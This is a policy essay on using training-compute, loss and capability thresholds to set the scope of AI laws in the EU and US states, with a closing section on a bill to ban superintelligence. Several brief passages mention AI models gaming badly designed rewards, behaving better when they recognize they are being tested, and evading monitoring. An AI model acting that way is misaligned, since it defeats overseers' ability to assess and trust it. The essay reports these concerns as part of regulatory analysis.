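Recital 111 of the EU's AI Act counts the compute used for any work meant to make the model more capable before its release, and its examples are pre-training, fine-tuning and generating synthetic data. The state laws count the compute used for the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification.

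The developer in the 90-day example would therefore have to add the operations from its later stages to the 5 × 10^25 it used at first. If it used as many again on reinforcement learning, it would reach the American threshold. If it instead used them to run an older model to write training text, it is less clear whether they would count. Under the statutes, the total "shall include" the listed stages, which leaves room for others, but a court might hesitate to add a large item that the legislature left out.

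An abandoned run probably does not count toward a later model, because its operations contributed nothing to that model. But if the developer restarted from a saved copy of the half-trained model, the earlier operations would be part of the same run. In California and New York, a "frontier developer" includes a company that has started training a model and "intends to use" enough compute to cross the threshold, so the law can apply to a company months before its model is finished, even if the run later fails.

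Heim and Koessler advised lawmakers to count only pre-training compute, for three reasons. The research linking compute to performance measured pre-training, so it offered no basis for a combined total. Fine-tuning usually added only about 1% to the count, and about 14% in the largest ordinary case they knew. People also fine-tune the same model repeatedly, often outside the company that made it, so someone would have to keep updating the count.

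The second reason has weakened because developers now use far more compute for reinforcement learning than they did in 2024. The paper also reports that improvements after pre-training can raise a model's abilities as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute would. If a step that adds 1% to the count can do that, the total won't reflect most of the gain even if the law counts the step. Legislators in the EU and all three states rejected the advice, and their approach at least prevents developers from staying below the threshold by moving work out of pre-training.

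The hardest cases involve companies that modify someone else's model. If one company publishes a model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations, and a second company uses 2 × 10^25 more to improve it, the improved model is a frontier model under the state laws, because its total is 1.1 × 10^26. But California and New York define a frontier developer by the compute that "the person has used, or intends to use", and neither company has used 10^26 operations. On the most natural reading, neither would be a frontier developer. The engrossed Illinois bill leaves those words out of its definition, so the argument for covering the second company is a little stronger there.

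The EU's guidelines handle this better. The first company already has the heavier duties, since it passed 10^25 long before. The second becomes a provider only if it uses more than a third of the original compute to modify the model, which here means more than 3 × 10^25. It would therefore have new duties at 4 × 10^25 but not at 2 × 10^25. A modifier that cannot find out or estimate the original compute has to use a third of the general threshold instead. For a model with systemic risk that is about 3.3 × 10^24, roughly a ninth of the correct figure in this example. Developers often keep their totals secret, so the lower figure could apply in many cases.

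Pistillo and colleagues report that California's vetoed SB 1047 would have covered a modified version of a covered model if the modification took at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. New York legislators considered a special rule for distilled models but dropped it. CSIS thinks they probably realized that the rule would miss small but powerful models made in other ways.

### Who does the counting

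Developers count their own training operations. In the EU, they estimate the total before a large run and notify the Commission if they expect to cross the threshold. The guidelines accept any reasonable method with an error of up to 30%. An estimate of 9 × 10^24 could therefore be acceptable even if the true total were almost 1.2 × 10^25.

The states require less information. The public report that SB 53 requires for each new model includes its release date, languages and intended uses, but not its training compute. A developer that thinks it is below the threshold files nothing. Large developers in New York will have to submit a statement with their addresses, owners and contacts. The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* lets the new regulatory office require other information in this statement, so it could ask for compute totals, but only from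 companies that already accept that the law covers them.

Outsiders can sometimes check how much compute a developer used. Heim and Koessler note that a cloud provider knows how many chips a customer rented and for how long, and can confirm this without seeing the customer's code or data. SB 1047 would have required operators of large clusters to collect information about customers who might be training covered models. The state laws include no such duty, and when a developer owns its data centers, there is no outside provider to ask. Under the Treasury rule, an American investor may have to find out how much compute a Chinese company used, relying only on the company's statements and the investor's own reasonable inquiries.

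California may improve how SB 53 determines which companies it covers. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on carrying out the law, lists this among the choices the state still has to make. By January 1, 2027, the Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions of frontier model and frontier developer. Under the statute, as published by the Emerging Technology Observatory, the department must consider whether companies can work out their status before training starts, how simple that is, and whether anyone else can verify the answer.

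### The original case for counting compute

Heim and Koessler (2024) and the LawAI article (2025) made the fullest early case for compute thresholds. Lennart Heim co-wrote both, and they list largely the same advantages, so they are better read as one argument than as two independent ones.

Part of the argument for using training compute is that developers can calculate it cheaply from records they already keep. They can also estimate it before a large run, because they have to reserve chips and plan a budget. Regulators can therefore learn about a model while there is still time to prepare, whereas tests of its capabilities have to wait until the model exists.

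Another advantage is that a threshold can exempt universities, startups and individual researchers without naming them, because reaching a high total takes a great deal of money and specialized hardware. SB 1047 included cost directly, covering new models only if the compute had also cost more than $100 million. As computing gets cheaper, more of these developers can reach a given compute threshold.

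The most important argument for compute thresholds is that training compute is linked to capability. Researchers have found "scaling laws", which describe how a model's prediction errors fall as developers increase its training compute, along with its size and data. Models with fewer errors tend to be more capable, and more capable models can do more damage if someone misuses them or if they fail in wide use. Heim and Koessler also argue that this link makes the threshold hard to evade, since a developer that cuts compute to stay below it will usually get a weaker model.

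Each step in that chain is looser than the one before. The scaling laws describe prediction errors rather than abilities, which Pistillo and colleagues acknowledge sometimes appear in surprising leaps. Heim and Koessler's point about evasion holds for a given model design and training method, so it has little bearing on a developer that finds a more efficient method. Both papers accept that some models above a threshold will be harmless and some below it dangerous. The main dispute about compute-based laws is now whether the link between compute and capability is still strong enough.

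For these reasons, neither paper proposed that compute should settle how a company must treat its model. Heim and Koessler call a threshold an "initial filter". When a model crosses it, the government should learn about the model and the company should study its risks. That study, including tests of what the model can do, should then determine which safeguards the model needs. Lawmakers could require some precautions from the start, as long as companies could drop any that turned out to be unnecessary.

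Existing laws mostly use training compute to decide which developers must disclose information or manage risks. Executive Order 14110 required reports but did not limit what companies could release. State laws that use compute thresholds require large developers to publish their own safety plans and follow them. The EU goes further by requiring providers to reduce systemic risks, but what they must do depends on the risks they find.

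This limits the burden of covering the wrong model. A small developer that trained a harmless model with 2 × 10^26 operations would have to publish a short report, while a larger developer would also have to assess the model's risks and publish a summary. In *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, compares the three state laws and argues that required transparency is the right place to start because AI changes faster than detailed rules can. Failing to cover a dangerous model below the threshold is a more serious mistake, because the law then gives nobody a reason to examine it.

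Pistillo and colleagues suggest that compute could also be used without a threshold. A court could treat a very large training run as evidence that a developer should have foreseen some harm, and an agency could consider compute when assessing a threat to national security. Compute would then be one piece of evidence among several, so a training run of 9.9 × 10^25 operations would be treated much like one of 1.01 × 10^26.

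### Changing the threshold

Heim and Koessler saw more efficient training methods as a reason to lower a compute threshold. They thought that if regulators learn that models just above the threshold are safe, or if compliance starts to burden small companies, regulators should raise it. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* adds that lawmakers should be able to replace the metric as well as change the number.

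The laws give different bodies a role in updating their thresholds. The European Commission can amend the 10^25 threshold and add other benchmarks by delegated act, a form of secondary legislation that the European Parliament or the member states can block. California's Department of Technology can only recommend that the legislature make changes. New York's office will suggest updates in its yearly reports starting in 2028, and the Illinois bill provides for a similar report starting in 2029.

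The FRONTIER Act would let a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security change the compute, revenue and spending thresholds by regulation. According to the summary from Trahan's office, the Under Secretary could only raise them. The Under Secretary could therefore release companies from the law as computing got cheaper, but lowering a threshold to cover a small model that turned out to be dangerous would take a new act of Congress.

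## Does training compute still pick out the most capable models?

California, New York and Illinois all define a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer, and some of those models set new performance records, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026).

### Frontier models below the American threshold

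Kaplan's statement covers most of the year's Claude models. It also leaves out three models that Anthropic has not released, the latest of which outscores every public Claude model. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, added that many of the released models took far fewer than 10^26 operations and that outsiders tend to overestimate the totals, according to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心. He also confirmed that the totals include reinforcement learning and other work after pre-training, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a thread on the forum LessWrong. The low figures therefore don't result from leaving out a stage of training.

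Outsiders have had to guess which models remain above the threshold. Vladimir Nesov, who publishes estimates of training runs on LessWrong, replied in the same thread that the statement is consistent with Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, having used more than 10^26 operations in training. He thinks that Opus 5.5 probably did too, but that the later Opus 4 models probably did not and Opus 5 may not have. If he is right, the threshold still covers Anthropic's strongest public model but misses some that advanced the frontier earlier in the year.

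A Claude model below 10^26 is not a frontier model under the three state laws, so Anthropic can release it without the public report those laws require. Anthropic is still a frontier developer if it has trained, or started to train, at least one model above the threshold. A company that kept every model below 10^26 would have no duties under these laws, whatever its revenue. Kaplan thinks a leading company could do this. If AI research keeps getting more productive, a developer might stay at the frontier without any single run above 10^26, even without slowing its research.

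The EU's threshold of 10^25 operations is less likely to miss the most capable models. A model that took much less than 10^26 operations could still have taken 3 × 10^25, and the Commission can designate models below its threshold. Since June 2026, Anthropic has asked for a threshold of 10^25 for large developers. State officials learned about the gap from a company's blog post because none of the state laws requires developers to publish their training compute.

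### Why developers need fewer operations

Better training methods are one reason training compute has become a less reliable guide to capability. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks (standard tests). They gave each model a capability number and each benchmark a difficulty number, set so that a model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. This let them compare models that had never taken the same test. They then used estimates of training compute to separate the gains due to more compute from those due to better methods. The training compute needed to reach the same capability falls about sixfold each year, according to Epoch AI's summary of the same title.

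At that rate, roughly sixfold a year, a capability that takes 10^26 operations today would take 1.7 × 10^25 in a year and 2.8 × 10^24 in two, falling below the EU's threshold of 10^25 after about 15 months. The estimate may be somewhat high, because developers increasingly tune models to popular benchmarks and later models have had more reinforcement learning. If the true rate were threefold a year, the fall would take about 25 months, which is still quick compared with most legislation.

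The leading developer can use a sixfold efficiency gain to train a more capable model, so it won't necessarily need fewer operations. In Nesov's example, if Fable 5 took 3 × 10^26 operations and newer methods cut the compute by a factor of three, repeating Fable 5 would still take 10^26 operations, and a model as good as Fable 5.2 would take more. On this view, efficiency mostly helps companies that are catching up. But Kaplan's disclosure shows that some models below the threshold advanced the frontier, so the leaders have benefited too.

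The mismatch was already visible in 2025. The table compares some of Ho and colleagues' capability estimates with the list of models trained using more than 10^26 operations that the research group Epoch AI had compiled by May 2026.

| Model | Estimated capability | On the list above 10^26? |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (high) | 2.65 | No |
| o3 (high) | 2.51 | No |
| Grok 4 | 2.51 | Yes |
| o1 (high) | 2.28 | No |
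| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 2.22 | No |
| o1-mini (high) | 2.16 | No |
| GPT-4.5 | 2.09 | Yes |
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 1.60 | No |

Outsiders made that list, so a model might be missing only because they lacked a good estimate of its training compute. GPT-4.5 is the clearer case. The forum post *How to Update If Pre-Training is Dead* estimates that its pre-training took about 3 × 10^26 operations, if OpenAI used 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips for three months. But GPT-4.5 scores below o1-mini, a small model that OpenAI released months earlier.

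The difference between those two models is mostly reinforcement learning. Developers use it to train "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Kaplan's post compares models on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. OpenAI's GPT-4o scores 127, o1 142.5 and o3 149, although all three predicted text almost equally well after pre-training. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet, which were also about equal after pre-training, score 130, 132.9 and 140.5. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, concludes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that nearly all of OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came after pre-training, apart from GPT-4.5, which was simply larger.

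The state laws count reinforcement learning, but adding up operations treats them all as equal. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute based AI policies* explains that the stages of training contribute unequally to capability. The spread of reasoning models also coincided with faster progress. According to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the best score on Epoch's index grew almost twice as fast over two years as over the previous two. As a result, regulators lost a useful way to forecast capabilities. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) points out that when pre-training drove most of the gains, they could follow purchases of chips and energy and roughly predict what the next model would be able to do.

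Distillation is another way to get more capability from fewer operations. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 reasoning model along with smaller models trained on about 800,000 examples, most of them written by R1. It reported that the 14-billion-parameter version solved 69.7% of the problems from a hard 2024 mathematics competition, compared with 79.8% for R1, which has 671 billion parameters. If each example were 10,000 tokens long, training the small model on all of them once would take about 7 × 10^20 operations, less than a ten-thousandth of the EU's threshold. The small model's total would not include the operations used to train R1.

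Finally, a model can do more if its user lets it work for longer, and training compute doesn't include that extra work. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) with different token limits. According to AISI's *More compute, more capability*, raising the limit from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved scores on software engineering tasks by about 25%. AISI also estimates the length of cybersecurity task, measured by the time a skilled person needs, that a model has an 80% chance of completing. For the best models, that length rose from roughly 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens to 14 hours with 50 million.

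Processing fifty million tokens with a 400-billion-parameter model takes about 4 × 10^19 operations, which is tiny compared with a training run. It would take 2.5 million such tasks to reach 10^26. Any customer with a moderate budget can therefore get abilities that the developer's training total does not reflect. The effect varies by field. On a health benchmark, every model stopped improving within its usual limit, probably because an agent can test its own code by running it but has no such check on medical advice.

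### How Hooker's 2024 critique has held up

Hooker (2024) argued in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* that the link between compute and risk was uncertain and changing quickly, and that thresholds as governments had written them would probably fail to reduce risk. Hooker noted that better data, better training methods and extra computation when a model is used can all make it more capable without a larger training run.

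Hooker's argument has held up better than some of the evidence for it. One of Hooker's examples was Falcon 180B, an open model with 180 billion parameters that did worse on a public leaderboard than Llama 3 8B, with 8 billion. But this compared a weak large model with a newer small one. The strongest models of 2024 were still among the largest, so a threshold could have worked well at the frontier even if many large models were poor. Kaplan's disclosure is stronger evidence because it concerns models that led the field.

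Hooker also argued that researchers are bad at predicting which abilities will appear at a given amount of compute, and GPT-4.5 shows that this has proved right. Progress over time has been more regular. Ho and colleagues found that the best models improved roughly linearly, by about 0.55 units a year on their capability scale (95% confidence interval 0.45 to 0.67). A regulator could probably have forecast how capable the best model of 2025 would be, but not how many operations it would take to train.

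Lawmakers have partly answered another complaint, that they had not specified what to count. The state laws passed since then list the stages to include, but do not mention synthetic data. Lawmakers did not answer Hooker's objection that nobody had justified 10^26 over a larger or smaller number. All three states adopted the figure from President Biden's 2023 order.

In 2024, no model in use had been trained with more than 10^26 operations. Hooker called the compute thresholds precautionary because they were aimed at future models and did not address the risks of existing ones. Some of those risks, such as memorizing private data, grow with a model's size but arise far below 10^25 operations. The thresholds now cover some existing models, though still not many, so Hooker's description is partly outdated.

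### How many models a threshold covers

Epoch AI's list in May 2026 had three models above 10^26 and about fifteen more above 10^25. To match the forecast of 30 above 10^26 by 2027, the number of models above that threshold would have to grow tenfold in the 19 months to the end of that year.

Kaplan's disclosure gives reasons to doubt both the list and the forecast. Nesov had estimated that the initial training of the Opus 4 models took about 3 × 10^26 operations. After the disclosure, Nesov reworked the estimate around a run a quarter of that size, which would be below the American threshold. Outside estimates that can be wrong by a factor of four will put many models on the wrong side of a threshold. The forecast also assumed that developers would keep making their runs larger, but they have less need to do so if better methods can substitute for more computation.

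The largest training runs seem to be growing. Nesov guesses that Anthropic's next big pre-training run, which the company has postponed to January 2027, will take about 1.5 × 10^27 operations, or 15 times the American threshold of 10^26. The most likely result is a wider spread, with a few very large models far above the threshold and a larger number of strong ones below it.

A lower threshold would cover that second group but would also bring in smaller companies. In October 2026, Anthropic representatives were showing members of Congress a draft safety bill, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. The draft treats models trained with more than 10^25 operations as frontier models. David Sacks, a technology investor who became President Trump's AI adviser in 2025, objected on October 17 that 10^25 might no longer be the frontier. He wrote that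 some of the bill's ideas could be reasonable if they applied only to true frontier companies, but that as written it would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley", according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026).

Sacks is right that startups can afford 10^25 operations. The 16,000-chip cluster in the earlier example would need about 18 days, or roughly 7 million chip-hours. At $2 per chip-hour, that costs about $14 million, compared with $140 million for 10^26. A well-funded startup could pay $14 million now, and the cost will fall as chips improve.

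The main reply to Sacks is that the proposal considers company size as well as training operations. Under the framework Anthropic published in June, the rules would cover only companies that train very large models and have annual AI revenue above $500 million or AI research spending above $1 billion, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). If the bill keeps that test, a startup that spent $14 million on a training run would be exempt. Cheaper chips would not change this, although more companies will reach $500 million in revenue as the industry grows.

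Anthropic's reply to critics of its draft bill dealt with other matters. Anthony Cimino, who leads the company's federal affairs team, named four main criticisms, which concerned the bill's effect on state laws, the power to block models, the level of harm that triggers that power, and the lessons of the summer's security incidents. Mowshowitz reproduces the reply in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* and attacks the bill as too weak.

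### Closing the loopholes

A developer evades a compute threshold by arranging the training or the paperwork to keep the counted operations low while the model stays the same. Finding a better method that needs fewer operations is not evasion. Compute thresholds allow evasion in three main ways.

A developer can avoid legal duties by stopping training just below the threshold, and the model will be about as capable as one just above it. The EU's guidelines make this easier by accepting estimates with errors of up to 30%. Requiring notice at a lower threshold would solve this. If the true total can exceed the estimate by 30%, developers should have to notify the regulator once their estimate reaches about 7.7 × 10^24 FLOP. The notice could be one page, with the heavier duties still starting at 10^25. Duties that increase in steps would also help, because a developer would gain little by staying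 just below any one step.

A developer can also split a run between companies. A rule can cover subsidiaries by adding up the operations of every company under common control, as the US toxics inventory does for factories on one site. Independent companies are harder to cover. If one sells a partly trained model to another, the finished model can pass 10^26 operations although neither company is a frontier developer on the most natural reading of California's and New York's laws. A better rule would count all the operations used to train the model, whichever company performed them, require the seller to disclose the running total, and place the duties on whoever takes the model past the threshold.

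The EU treats anyone who modifies a model as a provider if the modification uses a third of the model's original training compute. This rule has a similar gap. Four companies could each add 30% of the original compute in turn, more than doubling the total, and none would become a provider if regulators compared each addition with the original. A running total would close this gap too, but it would need an exception for small changes. Otherwise, a hobbyist whose small change pushed a model over the threshold could become responsible for the whole model. California's vetoed SB 1047 included such an exception.

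The last method is to leave stages out of the count. A developer in the United States might move work from pre-training into generating synthetic data, which the EU counts but the state laws do not list. American legislators could copy the EU's wording. They should also specify whether reinforcement learning includes the operations used to generate the answers a model is rewarded for, since the state laws do not mention these operations and they can be a large part of the total.

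A compute threshold also needs a rule for number formats. Modern chips can do more than twice as many operations a second with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones, so an estimate based on chip count and running time can be off by a factor of two or more if it uses the speed for the wrong format. Part of Nesov's revision for the Opus 4 models came from assuming a 16-bit format. Legislators could require developers to use the parameter-and-token method for pre-training, which gives the same answer for any format.

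Distillation is the hardest stage to count. If a law added the large model's operations to the small one's, almost every small model that learned from a frontier model would be above the threshold, including many harmless ones. If the law left out the large model's operations, a developer could train a very large model, keep it for internal use and sell only a distilled copy with a low count. The state laws would still cover the developer because it trained the large model, but the model its customers used would not count as a frontier model. A narrower rule could count the larger model's compute only when the same company, or one under common control, trained both, but it would miss companies that distil a competitor's model through its public service. Those cases need some direct measure of what the small model can do.

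### Keeping a threshold up to date

The simplest fix would be to index the threshold so that it changes automatically. If legislators had lowered 10^26 by a factor of six each year since October 2023, it would now be about 4 × 10^23. The lower threshold would cover any model about as capable as a 10^26 model would have been in 2023, which now includes many that nobody considers dangerous.

Hooker proposed instead setting the threshold each year at a percentile of the models released that year. This would keep the number of covered models more manageable, but that number would still depend on how many models were released. If the law covered the top 5% of 200 models, it would cover ten. If small companies then released another 200 small models, it would cover 20, even though the largest models were the same. Developers would also have to know the threshold before they started training, so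 it would have to come from the previous year's figures. Ranking by training compute would still put GPT-4.5 above o3, so Hooker also recommended an index that combines several measures of a model.

Scheduled reviews can change the metric as well as the number, but they are slow. If the sixfold estimate is right, methods will improve by a factor of 36 or more between California's first recommendation, due by January 1, 2027, and the first Illinois report in 2029. Each legislature would then still have to act on the advice. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, expected criteria such as training compute to go out of date quickly, and doubted that letting a regulator update them would be an easy solution. The FRONTIER Act, the main bill in Congress, would let officials raise its thresholds but not lower them. That would help with Sacks' objection,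 but Kaplan's disclosure is a reason to lower them.

A lower threshold with exemptions, as in Anthropic's framework, can take effect immediately. A threshold of 10^25 operations would probably cover most of the strongest models for now, and the revenue and spending tests would exempt startups. But whether a company was covered would depend mostly on those tests, and the compute threshold would mainly exclude large companies that sell AI products without training big models. The exemptions would also apply to a small company that trained a dangerous model cheaply, which becomes more likely as training methods improve.

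A regulator could deal with that company, and with distilled models, by designating them individually. The European Commission already has this power for general-purpose models, and the US Environmental Protection Agency used a similar one to add 29 sterilization plants to the toxics inventory. Designating case by case is too slow to be the main rule, and companies can challenge each decision. The regulator also has to know about models below the threshold. A legislature could therefore require every developer above a certain size to report the total training compute of each model it releases, even if it is below the threshold. With such a requirement, California could have learned from its own files that most of Anthropic's 2026 models were below 10^26 operations.

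## Would measured capability or company size work better?

Even with a full record of training operations, California could not tell how capable each model was, because better methods produce a more capable model from the same number of operations. A scope rule could instead be based on how well a model predicts text or what it can do in tests. It could also cover companies above a certain size, regardless of their models.

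### How well a model predicts text

In a November 2026 OpenAI post, the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that AI developers adopt perplexity as a shared measure. A language model works through text one token at a time and gives every possible next token a probability. Its loss is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. Its perplexity is e raised to the power of that loss.

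Suppose a model gives the right token a probability of 50% in one place and 20% in another. The losses are 0.69 and 1.61, their average is 1.15, and the perplexity is about 3.2. The model is roughly as uncertain as if it were choosing among three equally likely tokens. Lower perplexity means better predictions.

OpenAI measures loss on text that it keeps out of training, currently its own internal code. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. Pachocki says a model at about 0.76 began producing groundbreaking results on open mathematical problems. He expects more "transformative capabilities" to appear between 0.70 and 0.68, though nobody knows which ones. He wants developers to agree on a limit, based on perplexity and other measurements, and to stop there until they reach a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring their models.

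A loss limit deals with one weakness of compute thresholds. If a developer reaches the same loss with a sixth of the operations, its model may drop below a compute threshold, but its loss is unchanged. A staff member of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, made a similar point in a personal comment quoted by Mowshowitz. Developers can also track loss during training, so they could stop at an agreed loss.

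Anthropic co-founder and chief scientist Jared Kaplan replied on December 4. The Chinese technology outlet IT之家 reports the figures he used, which pair each model's loss with its score on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index.

| Model | Loss (lower is better) | Capability score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
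| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A loss limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, even though o3 was 12 points more capable. The reinforcement learning behind o3's gains barely changed its loss. A law that covered models below a certain loss would have the same flaw.

Pachocki had conceded in the original post that reasoning step by step makes a model far more capable without reducing its perplexity. The proposal's "other measurements" could account for that added capability. If a limit applied as soon as either the loss or a benchmark score passed a threshold, it could stop both GPT-4.5 and o3, but the benchmark score, not the loss, would trigger it for every reasoning model.

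The gap is more serious in some years than in others. Mowshowitz points out that the loss of OpenAI's models barely moved in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, but has fallen quickly since GPT-5.3. A loss threshold would have looked broken in 2025 and fairly useful in 2026. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that some of the recent fall could be a measurement artifact, and OpenAI admits that its test set is small.

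Kaplan also warned that a limit on loss alone would push developers toward more reinforcement learning, where badly designed rewards can teach a model to maximize its score or pursue goals its developers did not intend. Anthropic's automated tests give this worry some support, since its models with more pre-training got lower misalignment scores, from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5 down to 2.67 for Fable 5.2. But Kaplan said that models increasingly recognize when they are being tested, so the larger ones may just behave better when observed. Pachocki expects this awareness to grow as loss falls.

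Comparing loss between companies is harder than comparing it between one company's models. Loss is an average per token, and developers divide text into tokens differently. If two models each have a total loss of 250 on a passage, but one splits it into 250 tokens and the other into 300, the first scores 1.0 and the second 0.83. Microsoft could report a comparable figure, 0.819 for its MAI-2 Base model, only because it uses OpenAI's token system and had permission to use OpenAI's test set. Mustafa Suleyman, who leads Microsoft's AI work, suggested measuring loss per byte of text, which would remove the token problem but not settle whose text to use.

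A legal limit would also give a company trying to avoid being covered by the law a reason to make its loss look high, whereas companies normally try to score well on benchmarks. It could leave text like the test set out of its training data, and the model might be nearly as capable at everything else. This would be easy if the test set were OpenAI's code. A regulator would need its own varied, secret test set and would have to run the test itself.

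Loss thresholds would also need regular review. Some text is unpredictable, so loss can never reach zero, and nobody knows what the minimum is. Pachocki expects smaller reductions in loss to bring larger gains in ability as models approach that minimum. A drop from 0.80 to 0.78 and a later drop from 0.70 to 0.68 would look the same in a statute but might bring very different gains in ability.

### Testing what a model can do

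A capability threshold tests what a model can do directly, instead of inferring it from prediction errors. It might cover any model that scores above 150 on a general index, or any model that gives a novice substantial help in making a pathogen. Distilled models and reasoning models would get no special advantage, because the test applies to the finished model. Instead of a single limit on loss, Kaplan would combine capability benchmarks with tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, tracking of how much AI speeds up research, outside auditors who work inside the company, and a delay before a company uses a new model to build the next one.

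The main drawback of a capability rule is that a company cannot know in advance whether the law will cover its model, because developers can forecast a planned model's loss reasonably well but not which abilities that loss will bring. Ball and Ramakrishnan think dangerous properties are likely to emerge during training, when they are hardest to assess and may not yet have taken definite form. A developer could test saved copies during training, but someone would have to decide how often, and a law that applies only to capable models would not require anyone to run the early tests.

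Results also depend on how hard the testers try. When Anthropic released Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 2024, a forum post, *Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, inferred that the UK's AI Security Institute had received only shallow access to it. The post contrasted this with Google DeepMind, which had let outside testers turn down its safety filters. Testers who cannot switch off refusals, or who have only a few days, may miss capabilities that users later find with months of work and newer techniques. Results also change with the token limit, which few legislators would think to specify. Based on the institute's cybersecurity results, a law with a threshold of 8-hour tasks would cover the best models if they were tested with 50 million tokens but exempt them at 2.5 million.

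Capability scores are uncertain even when the testing is careful. Epoch AI puts Gemini 3 Pro at 154 on its index, with a confidence interval from 151.5 to 158.4. If the legal threshold were 155, neither the company nor the regulator could be confident whether the law applied. Compute estimates are uncertain too, but better records of chip use can settle a dispute over the number of operations. Resolving a dispute over capability may require new tests and a debate about which tests are relevant.

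Ball and Ramakrishnan raise a more basic objection. If a company comes under the law when it finds a dangerous ability in its model, it has a reason not to look, or not to publish what it finds. The public now relies on the largest developers for much of its information about AI risks, so such a rule could leave people less informed. Ball and Ramakrishnan would allow a trigger for models that clearly show highly dangerous abilities, if lawmakers wrote it cautiously.

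The incentive problem mostly disappears if the duty to test depends on something else, such as a developer's size or training compute. A developer covered on those grounds cannot escape by skipping the tests, because skipping them would break the law. The results can then be used to decide which safeguards a model needs, as Heim and Koessler proposed when they called compute an initial filter.

### The "precursor" traits in the superintelligence bill

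The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced on September 23, 2026, sets its scope by capability. It would ban superintelligence permanently, pause advanced AI development until a new federal department writes safety rules, and then require federal approval to deploy an advanced system. The bill is unlikely to pass Congress, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026).

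The sponsors, Sanders and Casar, have described superintelligence in two ways. Their one-page summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, covers any system that can "match or exceed" human performance across "a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so. Their press release, reprinted in the Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, describes an AI that exceeds human performance across most domains. The difference affects what a ban would cover. A model that equals a competent professional at programming, translation and contract drafting might meet the summary's test but would fall well short of the press release's. Both versions also include any system able to disempower humanity.

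The bill adds a second category for systems on the way to superintelligence. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) reports that the bill defines a "superintelligence precursor characteristic" as any trait that "could lead to" superintelligence and lists six. No one could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with any of them. The first is "the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development. Another is the ability to get around restrictions and hack into computers.

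*Reason*, a libertarian magazine, argues that this would outlaw models the leading laboratories already have. Its best evidence is the sponsors' press release, which says that today's models can break into computers despite restrictions and can "automate research to build smarter AI". *Reason* also cites METR's November estimate that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as in an earlier period, mostly because AI was helping with the research. It is debatable whether a doubling counts as "greatly" accelerating, but the bill also covers systems that automate the work at any speed.

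The sponsors do not seem to have answered this charge, and their stated aims suggest they might accept part of it. Casar said the bill would "immediately halt" AI's capacity to develop new AI in place of humans. Someone who thinks current models are dangerous would not call a ban on them over-inclusive. *Reason*'s objection to the bill's reach is stronger than its objection to the bill's aim. On a literal reading, a student who keeps an open coding model on a laptop possesses a system that can speed up AI research, even if the student uses it only for homework.

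The penalties make that reading worrying. Individuals could face up to 20 years in prison and companies the "corporate death penalty", which usually means forced dissolution. According to *Reason*, the criminal penalties would apply to reckless violations as well as intentional ones. The named traits give people better notice than "could lead to", but "greatly accelerate" would still be hard to defend in a criminal statute, given how strictly courts treat vague criminal laws.

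Sanders and Casar's summary suggests a milder approach. The new department would supervise the "removal" of some dangerous abilities, such as carrying out unauthorized cyberattacks, and the "destruction" of superintelligence. If the ban on precursors made the same distinction, a developer could retrain a model that had a listed trait, and possessing such a model would not immediately be a crime. The bill could also exempt people who only use a model that someone else built.

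Casar has since called for a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement, the process in which AI builds better AI, and has pointed to the larger bill as a guide to how the narrower one would work. But *Reason* found that the larger bill uses the term once and never defines it. Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* reports that when the sponsors announced the bill, Casar described the process as AI models building more advanced versions of themselves without human input. A law based on that description would be easy to avoid, because a company could have one engineer approve each step. The listed trait is too broad, since it covers a coding assistant that helps a human researcher. A narrower bill would need a measure between the two, such as the share of research decisions that people still make, but there is no agreed way to count those decisions.

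### Banning an outcome or the steps toward it

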